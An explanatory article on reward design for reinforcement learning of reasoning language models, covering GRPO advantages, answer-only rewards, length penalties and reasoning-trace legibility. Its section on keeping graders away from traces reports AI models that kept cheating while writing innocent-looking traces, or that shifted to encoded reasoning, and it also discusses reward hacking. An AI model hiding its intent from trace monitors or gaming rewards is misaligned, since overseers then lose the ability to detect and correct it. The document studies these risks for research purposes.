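# Reward functions for language-model reasoning that neither penalise elaborate valid arguments nor reward fluent wrong ones

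## How a reward shapes the way a model reasons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its behaviour a numerical score and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers now apply it heavily to large language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, mainly to improve their mathematics, programming and science. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. The *reward function*, which scores each output, can be a second language model or a few lines of code that compare an answer with a key. Many large language models write out their working, called the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before they answer.

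A reward function can penalise a sound argument because its wording is long, nested or odd, or give full reward to a fluent argument that is invalid. Both mistakes do more harm in training than they would in an exam. A student who loses a mark for a clumsy sentence still knows the proof, but penalising a model for the same sentence makes it less likely to write that proof again.

### Sample, score, adjust

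Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* summarises the training procedure as a cycle that samples several answers to each of many questions, adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct ones more likely, and repeats with the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. In one example, the model has to find the sum of all primes below 20. It lists the primes, adds them up and puts the total in a marked box. A short program extracts the boxed total, compares it with 77 and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is an *answer-only reward*, because the working doesn't affect the score.

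A reward that doesn't grade a model's reasoning can still change it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by rewarding only correct answers and the correct use of formatting tags. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew much longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try alternative routes without being taught to. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. These changes occur because training adjusts the probability of every token the model wrote on the way to an answer, so writing habits that accompany success become more frequent, whether or not they contributed to it.

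### The advantage

How hard training pushes, and in which direction, depends on a number called the *advantage*: how far an output's reward lies above or below the rewards of other outputs to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used way of computing it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy samples a group of G outputs to one question, the reward function gives them the rewards r₁ to r_G, and output i receives the advantage

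$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO scores each answer relative to the other answers sampled for the same question. Suppose the policy answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the two right answers and lowers it in the six wrong ones. If six of the eight had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only +0.58, and each wrong one −1.73.

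DeepSeek drew 64 outputs per question in the 2024 work and 16 for R1. GRPO keeps updates moderate by limiting how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability and by penalising drift from a reference copy of the model. Two limitations motivated *VeriGate* (2026), a proposal for changing GRPO. First, when all outputs in a group score alike, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. Second, because each output gets only one score, all its steps have the same advantage, so a faulty step in a successful answer becomes more likely along with the sound ones.

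### Where the score attaches, and where it comes from

A reward function can score the final answer, the whole text, each step or each token. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the total reward as a sum over tokens. If only the outcome is scored, every term except the last is zero. Step scores allow a nonzero term at the end of each step, and token scores allow one at every token. Scores for the final answer and for the whole text are both given at the last token, but they differ in how much of the output the scorer considers. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares answer-only, step-only and mixed rewards on a model with half a billion parameters.

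Developers often combine rewards that score different parts of a model's output. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek scored the final answer for mathematical correctness and the reasoning trace for the share of its words in the target language. It scored the entire response, including the trace, for harmlessness. It scored only the closing summary for helpfulness, to interfere as little as possible with the underlying reasoning.

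Pan and colleagues divide rewards by source into rules, trained models and the policy itself. Rules include the answer check, deductions for length, language counts and programs that verify formal proofs. Developers train a *reward model* to predict how good an output is, and a *process reward model* to do this for each step. An *LLM judge* is a general language model that follows a prompt to score or compare outputs, and some judges grade whole proofs. The reward can also depend on whether a weaker model can check the solution. Finally, the policy can supply its own reward, for example by a majority vote among its answers.

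DeepSeek did not use trained reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them through *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure.

### One problem, three solutions

A small problem illustrates the difference between judging wording and judging logic. The task is to find all primes p for which p + 2 and p + 4 are also prime. The only answer is p = 3, which gives 3, 5 and 7. Here are three solutions.

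> *Text A.* If p leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, then p + 2 is a multiple of 3. If it leaves remainder 2, then p + 4 is a multiple of 3. Both numbers are larger than 3, and a multiple of 3 larger than 3 is not prime. So p must itself be a multiple of 3, and the only prime multiple of 3 is 3. For p = 3 the three numbers are 3, 5 and 7, all prime. The answer is 3.

> *Text B.* Suppose that some prime p other than 3, for which p + 2 and p + 4 are prime as well, existed: then, since p, which as a prime other than 3 is no multiple of 3, would leave on division by 3 a remainder of either 1, in which case p + 2, which is larger than 3, would be a multiple of 3 and so not prime, or 2, in which case the same would hold of p + 4, the supposition contradicts itself whichever case obtains, and 3, for which the numbers, being 3, 5 and 7, are all prime, is the only answer.

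> *Text C.* Primes become steadily rarer as numbers grow, so we should expect three primes this close together only near the start. Taking p = 3 gives 3, 5 and 7, which are all prime. The next candidates fail, because p = 5 and p = 7 both give 9, and p = 11 and p = 13 both give 15. Since primes keep thinning out, the pattern cannot return. Therefore the only such prime is p = 3.

Texts A and B contain the same proof. Both show that if p leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, then p + 2 is a multiple of 3, and if it leaves a remainder of 2, then p + 4 is. Both then use the fact that no multiple of 3 above 3 is prime, and both check that p = 3 works. Text A goes through the remainders and concludes that p = 3, while Text B assumes that p is not 3 and derives a contradiction. Anyone who rejects a step in one has to reject its counterpart in the other, so their logic deserves equal credit.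 A developer may still reasonably prefer Text A, but only for its presentation.

Text C argues from the facts that four larger primes fail and that primes thin out, but neither fact rules out a later prime that works. The same reasoning fails on a similar problem, which is to find the primes p for which p + 2 and p + 6 are also prime. Here 5, 11 and 17 work, then 19, 23, 29, 31 and 37 all fail, and someone who reasoned as in Text C would declare the list complete. But 41 works (41, 43, 47), and so do 101 and 881, even though primes thin out just as much in this problem as in the first. The remainder argument correctly does not apply to the new problem, because a prime that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 no longer produces a multiple of 3.

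So Text C ends with a true answer but gives no reason to believe that it is the only one, and its argument does not deserve full marks. The case is not contrived, since *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) documents the same combination in grade-school mathematics.

### Length, intricacy, legibility and fluency

Discussions of what makes a trace good or bad tend to run four properties together, and the three texts pull them apart.

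*Length* is the number of words or tokens. Texts A, B and C have roughly 90, 100 and 80 words, so a length penalty would favour C, the invalid one.

*Intricacy* concerns structure: nested clauses, suppositions that the writer later withdraws, case splits, backtracking and switches of language. *Elaborate reasoning* is reasoning with intricate wording. Text B has hardly more words than Text A but is far more intricate. Depth of nesting is easy to measure. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) asked models who had done what to whom in sentences with one to six nested clauses. Three models from that year, run without extended reasoning, got about 80% right at one level of nesting and between 24% and 52% at six. From the third level on, they did better on plausible sentences than on absurd ones with identical syntax.

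Reasoning versions of the models did better, and newer ones may do better still. The pattern is still worrying for grading, because a grader that loses track of the structure and relies on what sounds likely could misread Text B and pass Text C.

*Legibility* is how easily a given reader can follow and check a text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) take the reader to be the human who asked the question and rate the legibility of traces from 0 to 4. They state that the scale does not measure whether the reasoning is correct, and they do not deduct for verbosity or wrong turns. But a mix of languages lowers a trace's score to 2, and the model that applied the scale lowered some scores because the structure was "very convoluted". Text C would presumably get a 4, and Text B might not. That difference is acceptable in a measure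 of legibility, but it would be a fault if the score were used to grade logic.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how useful reasoning traces are to weaker language models. They gave two small models longer and longer opening portions of traces from 12 reasoning models and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. Traces from Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens and ranked seventh of the twelve in usefulness, while those from OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens and ranked second. A shorter trace is therefore not necessarily more legible, at least for readers of this kind, which may need the steps that a terse trace leaves out.

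*Fluency* is how natural and well-formed a text is, whether or not its logic holds. Text C is very fluent. Training on answers seems to produce something close to fluency as a by-product. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) reports that such training made the steps of traces more coherent with one another on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but warns against treating this as a gain in validity.

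Validity, meaning that each step follows from what came before, is separate from all four. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, gives the example of deleting a step from a correct solution. The next step then seems to come from nowhere, but it is still valid because it follows from the earlier steps.

### The two errors

A *false penalty* is a lower reward given to a valid argument because of its wording, and a *false reward* is a high reward given to a logically wrong argument. The nearest established terms are false negative and false positive, respectively. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, defines these terms against the reward the designer intends, which is usually based on whether the final answer is correct. It adds that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.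 Text C is an example of this. "False negative" is a looser match for false penalty, because deducting a tenth of a point for nested wording is a false penalty even though no checker has rejected the argument.

Let ρ⁺ be the share of incorrect outputs that a checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If these errors are random, they multiply the useful signal by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, and mostly slow learning down. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on the MATH-500 competition problems. A rule-based checker had ρ⁺ = 0 and ρ⁻ = 0.104, so J is about 0.90; a language-model checker had ρ⁺ = 0.336 and ρ⁻ = 0.162, so J is about 0.50. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers and language-model judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit.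 These rates measure errors on final answers, not how often a scorer would mistake Text B for a bad proof or Text C for a good one.

Errors that depend on wording are also systematic, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks, in which the checker wrongly accepted outputs that contained a certain word. With accurate rewards, the model solved 85.6% of the tasks at the first attempt. When the checker wrongly accepted outputs that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, and when the trigger was "python", it ended at 0.6%.

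Under GRPO, either error changes the policy update. The table shows the three texts grouped with a fourth output, D, which wrongly answers "3 and 5", and scored in three ways. Each cell gives the reward and then the advantage.

| Reward function | Text A | Text B | Text C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1; +0.58 | 1; +0.58 | 1; +0.58 | 0; −1.73 |
| Answer, with a deduction for nested wording | 1; +0.94 | 0.4; −0.47 | 1; +0.94 | 0; −1.41 |
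| Validity of the argument | 1; +1 | 1; +1 | 0; −1 | 0; −1 |

The answer-only reward treats A and B alike and falsely rewards C. The deduction keeps that false reward and adds a false penalty for B. Text B still receives a positive reward of 0.4, but this is below the group mean of 0.6, so its advantage is negative, and training makes a valid proof less likely and an invalid one more likely. Only the last row rewards each text correctly, and it requires a scorer that can recognise validity.

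Even small deductions can do harm. If a rule takes 0.01 off the reward for one nested proof in a group of four valid proofs, the rewards are 1, 0.99, 1 and 1, and the nested proof gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as the wrong answer in the first row of the table. This happens because dividing by the standard deviation stretches even slight differences to the same scale. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division and would give the nested proof an advantage of −0.0075.

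False rewards are hard to detect from the training record. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse checkers that accept every correct response and some incorrect ones. They show that the average reward can rise while correctness falls, and prove that the complete training record looks the same whether or not some of the accepted responses are wrong. After an answer-only run, the log would show a reward of 1 for both Text A and Text C, and further logging would not distinguish them. Telling them apart requires an outside judgement, which Moya and colleagues obtain by auditing a portion of the accepted responses for true correctness. In their experiments, a correction based on those audits reduced the accepted errors, and correct responses became more frequent.

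## Rewarding only the final answer

The best-known published recipes for training reasoning models rely mainly on the answer-only reward. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* points out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained this way, and that Kimi k1.5 mostly was too. Most of this reward's strengths and weaknesses arise because it does not depend on the reasoning trace.

### The case for ignoring the trace

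An answer-only reward always gives the same score to two outputs with the same final answer. Text A would keep its full point if half of it were in Chinese, or if it reached the remainder argument only after three abandoned attempts. Developers therefore know without testing that the wording of the trace doesn't affect the reward. If they used a reward model or an LLM judge, they would have to test whether it marks down unusual wording, and they could never test every wording.

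Fluency doesn't raise the reward either. A well-written solution that ends in the wrong answer "3 and 5" gets 0. If the program can tell right answers from wrong ones, it rewards a flawed argument only when the argument happens to reach the right answer. An LLM judge is more prone to false rewards because good prose can sway it whatever the answer is.

A valid argument can still lose its reward for reasons that have little to do with its logic. The program has to find and recognise the final answer, and the rule-based checker that Gupta and Joshi describe rejected about a tenth of the correct answers on MATH-500. Developers also cap the number of tokens in an output. A trace that hits the cap before it states an answer gets 0, however sound it is, and long traces full of case splits and backtracking are the most likely to hit it. In one test of DeepSeek-R1 through a commercial host, many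 outputs had no final answer, apparently because the trace had used up the available tokens.

Intricate wording can also become rarer if the policy makes more mistakes when it nests one supposition inside another. A smaller share of its nested traces will then end in right answers, so training will make nesting less frequent. This isn't a false penalty, because every nested trace that reaches the right answer still receives the full point.

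### How often a right answer hides a bad argument

The answer-only reward also pays for Text C, and the question is how common such cases are. Let v be the share of a policy's outputs whose argument is valid, h the chance that a valid argument ends in the right answer (normally close to 1), and g the chance that an invalid one does. The share of rewarded outputs with an invalid argument is then

$$F = \frac{(1-v)\,g}{v\,h + (1-v)\,g}$$

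Suppose 30% of the arguments are valid and all of these end in the right answer. If the answers are large whole numbers and an invalid argument has a 1% chance of reaching the right one, F is about 2%. If the questions are multiple-choice with four options and an invalid argument does no better than a guess, F is about 37%. So F rises when the answers are easy to guess and when the problems are too hard for the policy to argue properly.

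g works badly on the prime problem. Anyone who tries a few small numbers will find p = 3, and the proof is needed only to rule out other values. The same is true of many questions that ask for *all* the solutions or for the *largest* one. A search finds the answer, and the answer is the same whether or not the hard part of the argument was done.

Measuring F requires knowing which arguments are valid, and there is rarely a mechanical way to check natural-language traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* avoids this problem by using iGSM, a generator of artificial school word problems that records how each quantity depends on the others. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea, each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The task is to find how many organs the marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23,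 so numbers wrap round to 0 at 23. There are 21 manatees, each with 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which wraps to 16, and 21 × 16 wraps to 14.

Each sentence of a trace works out one quantity. A trace is valid if it defines every name before using it, uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes at each step, gets the arithmetic right, and ends with the quantity in the question. The checking program tests these four conditions and separately compares the final answer with the true one.

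The model had seen problems of up to 15 operations in training. The test used 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty.

| Operations | Right answers (of 4,096) | Right answers with an invalid trace | Share of right answers | All invalid traces | Share of invalid traces with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% | 49 | 41% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% | 810 | 32% |
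| 21 | 3,185 | 397 | 12.5% | 1,193 | 33% |
| 22 | 2,776 | 595 | 21.4% | 1,774 | 34% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% | 2,361 | 32% |

F, in the fourth column, rises from almost zero to nearly a third. The last column shows g, calculated from the study's counts, which hardly changes beyond the training range. Invalid traces were no more likely to reach the right answer on harder problems, so F rose because the model wrote more of them, from 49 at 15 operations to 2,361 at 23.

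A g of about one third is high for answers that can take 23 values, and the study's breakdown of the errors partly explains why. Many quantities in iGSM are 0, and a wrong value multiplied by 0 still gives the correct product. In one example, the model used the total for the wrong organ, then multiplied it by 0 and still reached the right answer. A developer who wants a low g should look for questions in which a mistake anywhere in the working changes the result.

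### What the 31.6% includes

The checker applies a stricter standard of validity than ordinary logic. In the manatee problem, the number of organs per manatee is the number of glands plus the number of ilea. A trace that adds the number of *manatees* to the number of ilea fails the check, although the problem states that the number of manatees equals the number of glands. A mathematician would accept that step, perhaps with a comment.

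The study sorts the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations by what went wrong. In 366 of them, the fault is visible without consulting the problem. All but 14 of these traces don't parse, for instance because the model defined a small u and then wrote a capital U. Some of these are probably slips of notation. In another 234, a step takes the wrong input but the value comes out the same, as in the manatee case or because both quantities are 0. The remaining 150 have plainer errors, mostly wrong values that a later multiplication by zero removed. These 150 make up 6.3% of the right answers at 23 operations. The corresponding shares are 0.1% at 15 operations and 2.1% at 20.

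The true share of bad arguments at the hardest level is probably between 6.3% and 31.6%, since some of the traces in the two groups left out must contain real mistakes. The share rises with difficulty whichever count is used.

The checker is also too lenient, because it tests which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. A trace can therefore pass after multiplying the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard. Errors of this kind account for all 20 traces at 15 operations that passed the check but gave a wrong answer, and for 124 of the 132 at 20 operations. An answer-only reward would correctly have given these traces 0. At 15 operations, then, the study contains no example of a sound argument being penalised by such a reward.

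### From a snapshot to training

The iGSM model is a small network of 124 million parameters, trained from scratch to imitate valid traces rather than by reinforcement learning. The study warns against extrapolating directly to the largest systems. The study's results show which outputs would earn an answer-only reward, but not how training on that reward would change the model.

The counts allow a rough estimate of how training would first push the model. Suppose all 4,096 outputs at 23 operations formed a single GRPO group, although real groups contain answers to only one question. With 58% of the answers right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.85 and each wrong one −1.18. The average advantage is +0.72 for traces that passed the check and −0.53 for those that failed it. Answer-only training would therefore favour valid arguments on the whole, even here, where many of the rewarded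 traces are invalid. This is a point in its favour that the 31.6% figure alone does not show.

But that push exists only because most invalid traces end in wrong answers, which makes their average negative. Once the policy answers nearly everything correctly, most groups contain only right answers and contribute nothing to training, so any bad arguments that remain by then will persist.

Evidence from models trained on final answers fits this. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, who had people mark errors in solutions to GSM8K word problems. Models trained with feedback on answers alone gave about as many wrong final answers as models trained with feedback on each step, but they reached more of their right answers through wrong steps.

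### How much the answer constrains the trace

If the trace isn't scored, its wording could in principle become unreadable. But an answer-only reward doesn't favour either of two words when the choice between them doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Outputs with either word then have the same expected advantage, which is zero because GRPO measures advantages from the group's mean. Over many updates, the pushes on this choice cancel out, apart from chance.

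Rewarding only the final answer does not steadily push the policy towards gibberish. But if chance or some other part of training makes the wording strange, the reward corrects it only when the strange wording leads to fewer right answers. Otherwise, any correction has to come from elsewhere, such as GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model.

How soon that happens depends on the problem. The iGSM study trained further models on deliberately damaged traces. For one model, it shuffled together all the tokens in the first tenth of each trace's sentences, about 21% of the text. The model learned to begin its own traces with a scrambled block, and none of them passed the checker. It still solved 98.5% of the problems at 15 operations and 60.1% at 23. The model trained on clean traces solved 98.8% and 58.0%, and two runs of the same recipe can differ by ten points at 23 operations.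 An answer-only reward would therefore not favour either model.

Heavier damage to the traces did lower accuracy, which fell to 74.9% on 15-operation problems when 30% of the sentences were scrambled. A third kind of model was trained on traces from entirely different problems. It correctly answered nearly every question of up to four operations, even though the traces it wrote were about other problems, but only 20% of those with 15 operations. Rewarding only the final answer therefore hardly constrains the trace on easy questions, but on hard ones the model needs its working, so useless working loses reward.

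All of these models learned to imitate corrupted reasoning that someone had put into their training data. The experiments show how disordered reasoning can be and still earn an answer-only reward, but they don't show whether reinforcement learning produces such disorder.

### The illegibility study and its re-run

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined the legibility of reasoning from 14 existing models. Ten were reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ, and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The models answered GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, without the usual answer options. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each reasoning trace, with higher scores for less legible text.

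Every reasoning model outside the Claude family sometimes produced nonsense phrases, random words or stray foreign characters, then returned to clear prose for its final response. In one R1 trace about a reaction of bromobenzene, the name Sibelius appears in the middle of a chemical term, and the trace ends as a jumble of several languages with a boxed answer. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which almost never wrote like this, so Jose suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause.

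Jose also tested whether the illegible passages helped the model. When he cut QwQ's traces off at the point where they became illegible and made the model answer at once, accuracy fell by 53%. Losing the illegible text may not explain the drop, because the cut also removed any legible reasoning that followed and forced the model to stop early. He then sampled 100 answers from QwQ to each question and found an average correlation of only 0.061 between legibility and correctness. He concluded that illegible reasoning is probably useful to the model but is no better than ordinary language. His preferred explanation was that training reinforces whole traces, and so preserves tokens that merely lead the model to its next useful step.

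The results for R1 have not held up. DeepSeek publishes R1's parameters, so many companies can host the model. Jose's requests had gone to a host called Targon. Another researcher later ran Jose's code with the same settings through a different host, Novita, on 100 questions with three answers each.

| DeepSeek-R1 | Targon (original) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
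| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, and the researcher who did the re-run found none of them meaningfully illegible. Novita's answers were also more accurate, which is evidence that the faulty set-up was Targon's. On the questions where Targon's traces had averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were incorrect, against 48% of Novita's. Both hosts seem to have used the same reduced numerical precision, so that doesn't explain the gap. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there is no official version to compare with. Still, the simplest explanation is that something was wrong with Targon's copy and that it produced much of the gibberish.

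Jose found the re-run convincing and accepted that bad hosting had contaminated his results, so the paper lacks good evidence for some of its conclusions. He also reported feedback that his grader had given some reasoning too high an illegibility score when it was legible but hard to follow, though as far as he could tell this was a smaller problem.

The smaller problem may be more instructive for anyone designing a reward. In a study, inflated scores add noise to an average. If a developer had used them as a reward, each one would have wrongly penalised the model, and training would have adjusted the model to avoid the penalty.

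### What remains of the evidence for drift

Some of Jose's findings may still hold. He thinks the results for the Qwen models, which include QwQ, depend less on the host, but he isn't confident of this. He also points out that illegible text could help a model more than no text but less than legible text, and the re-run did not test this. His findings on model size are not a safe basis for conclusions, because he reports in the paper's abstract that larger models of the same kind write less legibly, but elsewhere calls legibility mostly uncorrelated with size.

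Other evidence doesn't depend on hosting. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese, for example, appeared in DeepSeek's own training runs. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes training small models derived from R1 on mathematics under varying conditions. Several set-ups produced high accuracy together with nonsensical tokens in the traces, especially set-ups with a high sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. We would expect this from the arithmetic above, because a high temperature produces many odd tokens and a reward based only on the answer doesn't penalise those that leave the answer correct.

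The best-known odd traces from a commercial model are those of OpenAI's o3, which repeated words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" for no obvious purpose. They are weaker evidence than they seem. A researcher with access to earlier versions of the model reports that the extreme repetition appeared only after safety training, which acted on the traces directly, although the model was already using words in unusual senses before that. One participant in the online discussion *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* accepts that the weirdness is real but objects that the published examples are cherry-picked.

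The main counterexample in the same discussion is Claude, whose traces are ordinary readable English. If Anthropic trained Claude on answers alone, this would show that traces can stay legible without training that shapes their wording. But another participant argues that the traces clearly show signs of such training, in which case Claude isn't a counterexample. Outsiders can't settle this because they don't know the details of the training.

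A trace can lose its value to a reader by omitting steps as well as by using strange words, and an answer-only reward penalises neither. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps in detail. According to that report, the causes include greater ability, design decisions, training methods and the wish to save computation.

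Under some conditions, answer-only training leads models to write their reasoning traces in odd language. But the claim that it usually makes the traces unreadable relied heavily on data corrupted by one faulty host.

### Why developers keep graders away from the trace

Marking mathematics aside, developers care about readable traces because they search them for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that this can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone, and that researchers worry changes in training could undermine it.

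OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the safety documentation that a developer should have before it continues a large reinforcement-learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade the monitoring of their traces. Under that guideline, automated graders couldn't reward traces for being clear and honest.

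The reason for rewarding only the final answer is that a grader can judge a trace only by its text. As OpenAI explains in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, a model whose reward depends on its trace may learn to write a misleading one. It can raise its reward by changing the text without changing its behaviour. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites two experiments in which something like this happened. Baker and colleagues penalised bad intentions in the trace, and the resulting models kept cheating but wrote innocent-looking text. McCarthy and colleagues penalised particular strings, which led to encoded reasoning.

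How much grading it takes to do harm is less clear. OpenAI discovered that LLM graders had been shown the traces when scoring transcripts in some of the training of its recent models. It looked for damage to monitorability and reported finding none. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment, mostly agrees with that analysis. OpenAI has nevertheless kept its policy and is working on ways to prevent further accidents. Since the accident gave no support for the policy, the case for it rests on caution and on experiments that penalised specific content.

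The guideline makes no exception for graders that check logic, so a developer who follows it cannot reward a trace for being valid, even with a grader that never mistakes Text B for a bad proof. The developer can still ask the policy to set out its argument in the final response and use a proof grader on that. The trace could then be tangled without penalty, but an argument like Text C in the response would no longer earn full marks for ending in "3".

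## Penalties on length

Answer-only training tends to make traces longer than the problem requires. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a run in which a small Qwen model was rewarded only for correct answers and correct formatting. Its accuracy rose, but it also did more repetition and checking after reaching the right answer. Since all the tokens of an output share one advantage, training reinforces the unnecessary checking along with the thinking that found the answer. Many developers penalise length because the extra tokens use computing time and keep users waiting.

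Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, write the basic charge as

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma L & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where L is the number of tokens and γ is a small positive number. With γ = 0.00001, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.98 and one of 8,000 tokens earns 0.92. A wrong answer earns 0, so the charge looks far too small to hurt a long proof.

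### Why a small γ gives no protection

Suppose the policy answers a question correctly four times, in 2,000, 2,000, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. The mean reward is 1 − 3,500γ. Each short answer lies 1,500γ above the mean, the long one lies 4,500γ below it, and the standard deviation is about 2,598γ. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{short}} = \frac{1500\gamma}{2598\gamma} \approx +0.58, \qquad A_{\text{long}} = \frac{-4500\gamma}{2598\gamma} \approx -1.73$$

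γ cancels, so the result is the same for every positive γ. The long correct answer is penalised as heavily as a wrong answer among three right ones.

A length penalty also gives the wrong result for the three solutions to the prime problem. Suppose we penalise words instead of tokens, with Texts A, B and C at roughly 90, 100 and 80 words. The plain proof then gets an advantage of 0, the nested proof gets −1.22, which is a false penalty, and the invalid argument gets +1.22, which is a false reward.

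*APR* (2026) derives the same cancellation for any group of correct answers that differ only in length, unless the length penalty is about as small as the constant in the denominator. These groups provide no training signal under an answer-only reward, but with the penalty they train the policy only on length.

Wrong answers in the group bring the long correct answer's advantage closer to that of the short ones. If we add four wrong answers to the example and set γ = 0.00001, the long correct answer gets an advantage of +0.91 and the short ones +1.03. But this effect gives little protection when nearly all answers are correct, as *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out for groups with 15 correct answers out of 16. In a group with fourteen correct answers of 2,000 tokens, one correct answer of 8,000 tokens and one wrong answer, the long answer's advantage turns negative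 once γ exceeds about 0.000011.

*SmartThinker* (2026) avoids this by computing a ceiling for the coefficient in each group:

$$\lambda \le \frac{p_{\text{err}}}{\text{mean}(r^{\text{len}}) - \min(r^{\text{len}})}$$

Here p_err is the share of wrong answers and r^len is the length reward, which is zero for wrong answers and zero or negative for correct ones. Below the ceiling, no correct answer can have a negative advantage. When all answers are correct, p_err is 0 and the length penalty disappears. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* uses a looser criterion that protects a correct answer of average length but not necessarily the longest one.

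Other repairs change the training method. Under Dr. GRPO, the long answer in the first example gets −4,500γ, or −0.045 at γ = 0.00001, because γ no longer cancels out. This is still negative, but a developer can now make it small. *APR* uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every answer is correct. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, normalises rewards across a whole batch of questions and uses a crude penalty, cutting outputs off at a limit. It reports outputs over 70% shorter, with higher accuracy than earlier length-control methods, and attributes the usual loss of accuracy more to poor optimisation than to crude penalties. But a valid proof that runs past the limit still earns nothing.

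In some designs, the share of the reward that a long correct answer keeps affects both accuracy and answer length. *ExpThink* (2026) tested a reward that gives verbose correct answers a fixed fraction of the full reward. When the fraction was 0, the model learned to write very short answers and lost accuracy, and a fraction of 0.3 restored only part of the loss. Raising the fraction from 0.5 to 0.7 improved accuracy by 2 to 7 points on most tests, but answers grew by over 50%.

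Penalising wrong answers for length can also reinforce them. If both answers in a group of two are wrong and one is a single token longer, GRPO gives the shorter one an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1, so training makes the shorter wrong answer more likely. By GRPO's formula, the advantages keep these values however small the difference in length, although *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) argues that they grow without limit as the two lengths converge. The paper's remedy of penalising only correct answers for length still works, because two wrong answers then earn the same reward and both have zero advantage.

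### The length effect inside GRPO

GRPO can influence answer length even when the reward does not depend on it. The original method averages the training loss over the tokens of each answer, then over answers. Each token in an answer with advantage A and L tokens therefore gets a weight proportional to A/L.

In March 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, by Liu and colleagues, identified a bias caused by dividing each answer's loss by its length. If two wrong answers of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.58, each token of the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty, so training favours longer wrong answers. Among correct answers it favours shorter ones, because each token of an 8,000-token proof receives a quarter of the reinforcement given to each token of a 2,000-token proof with the same advantage. Liu and colleagues suggested that the bias could explain part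 of the growth in R1-Zero's traces, which many readers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. They found the same division by length in popular open-source versions of PPO, an older training method.

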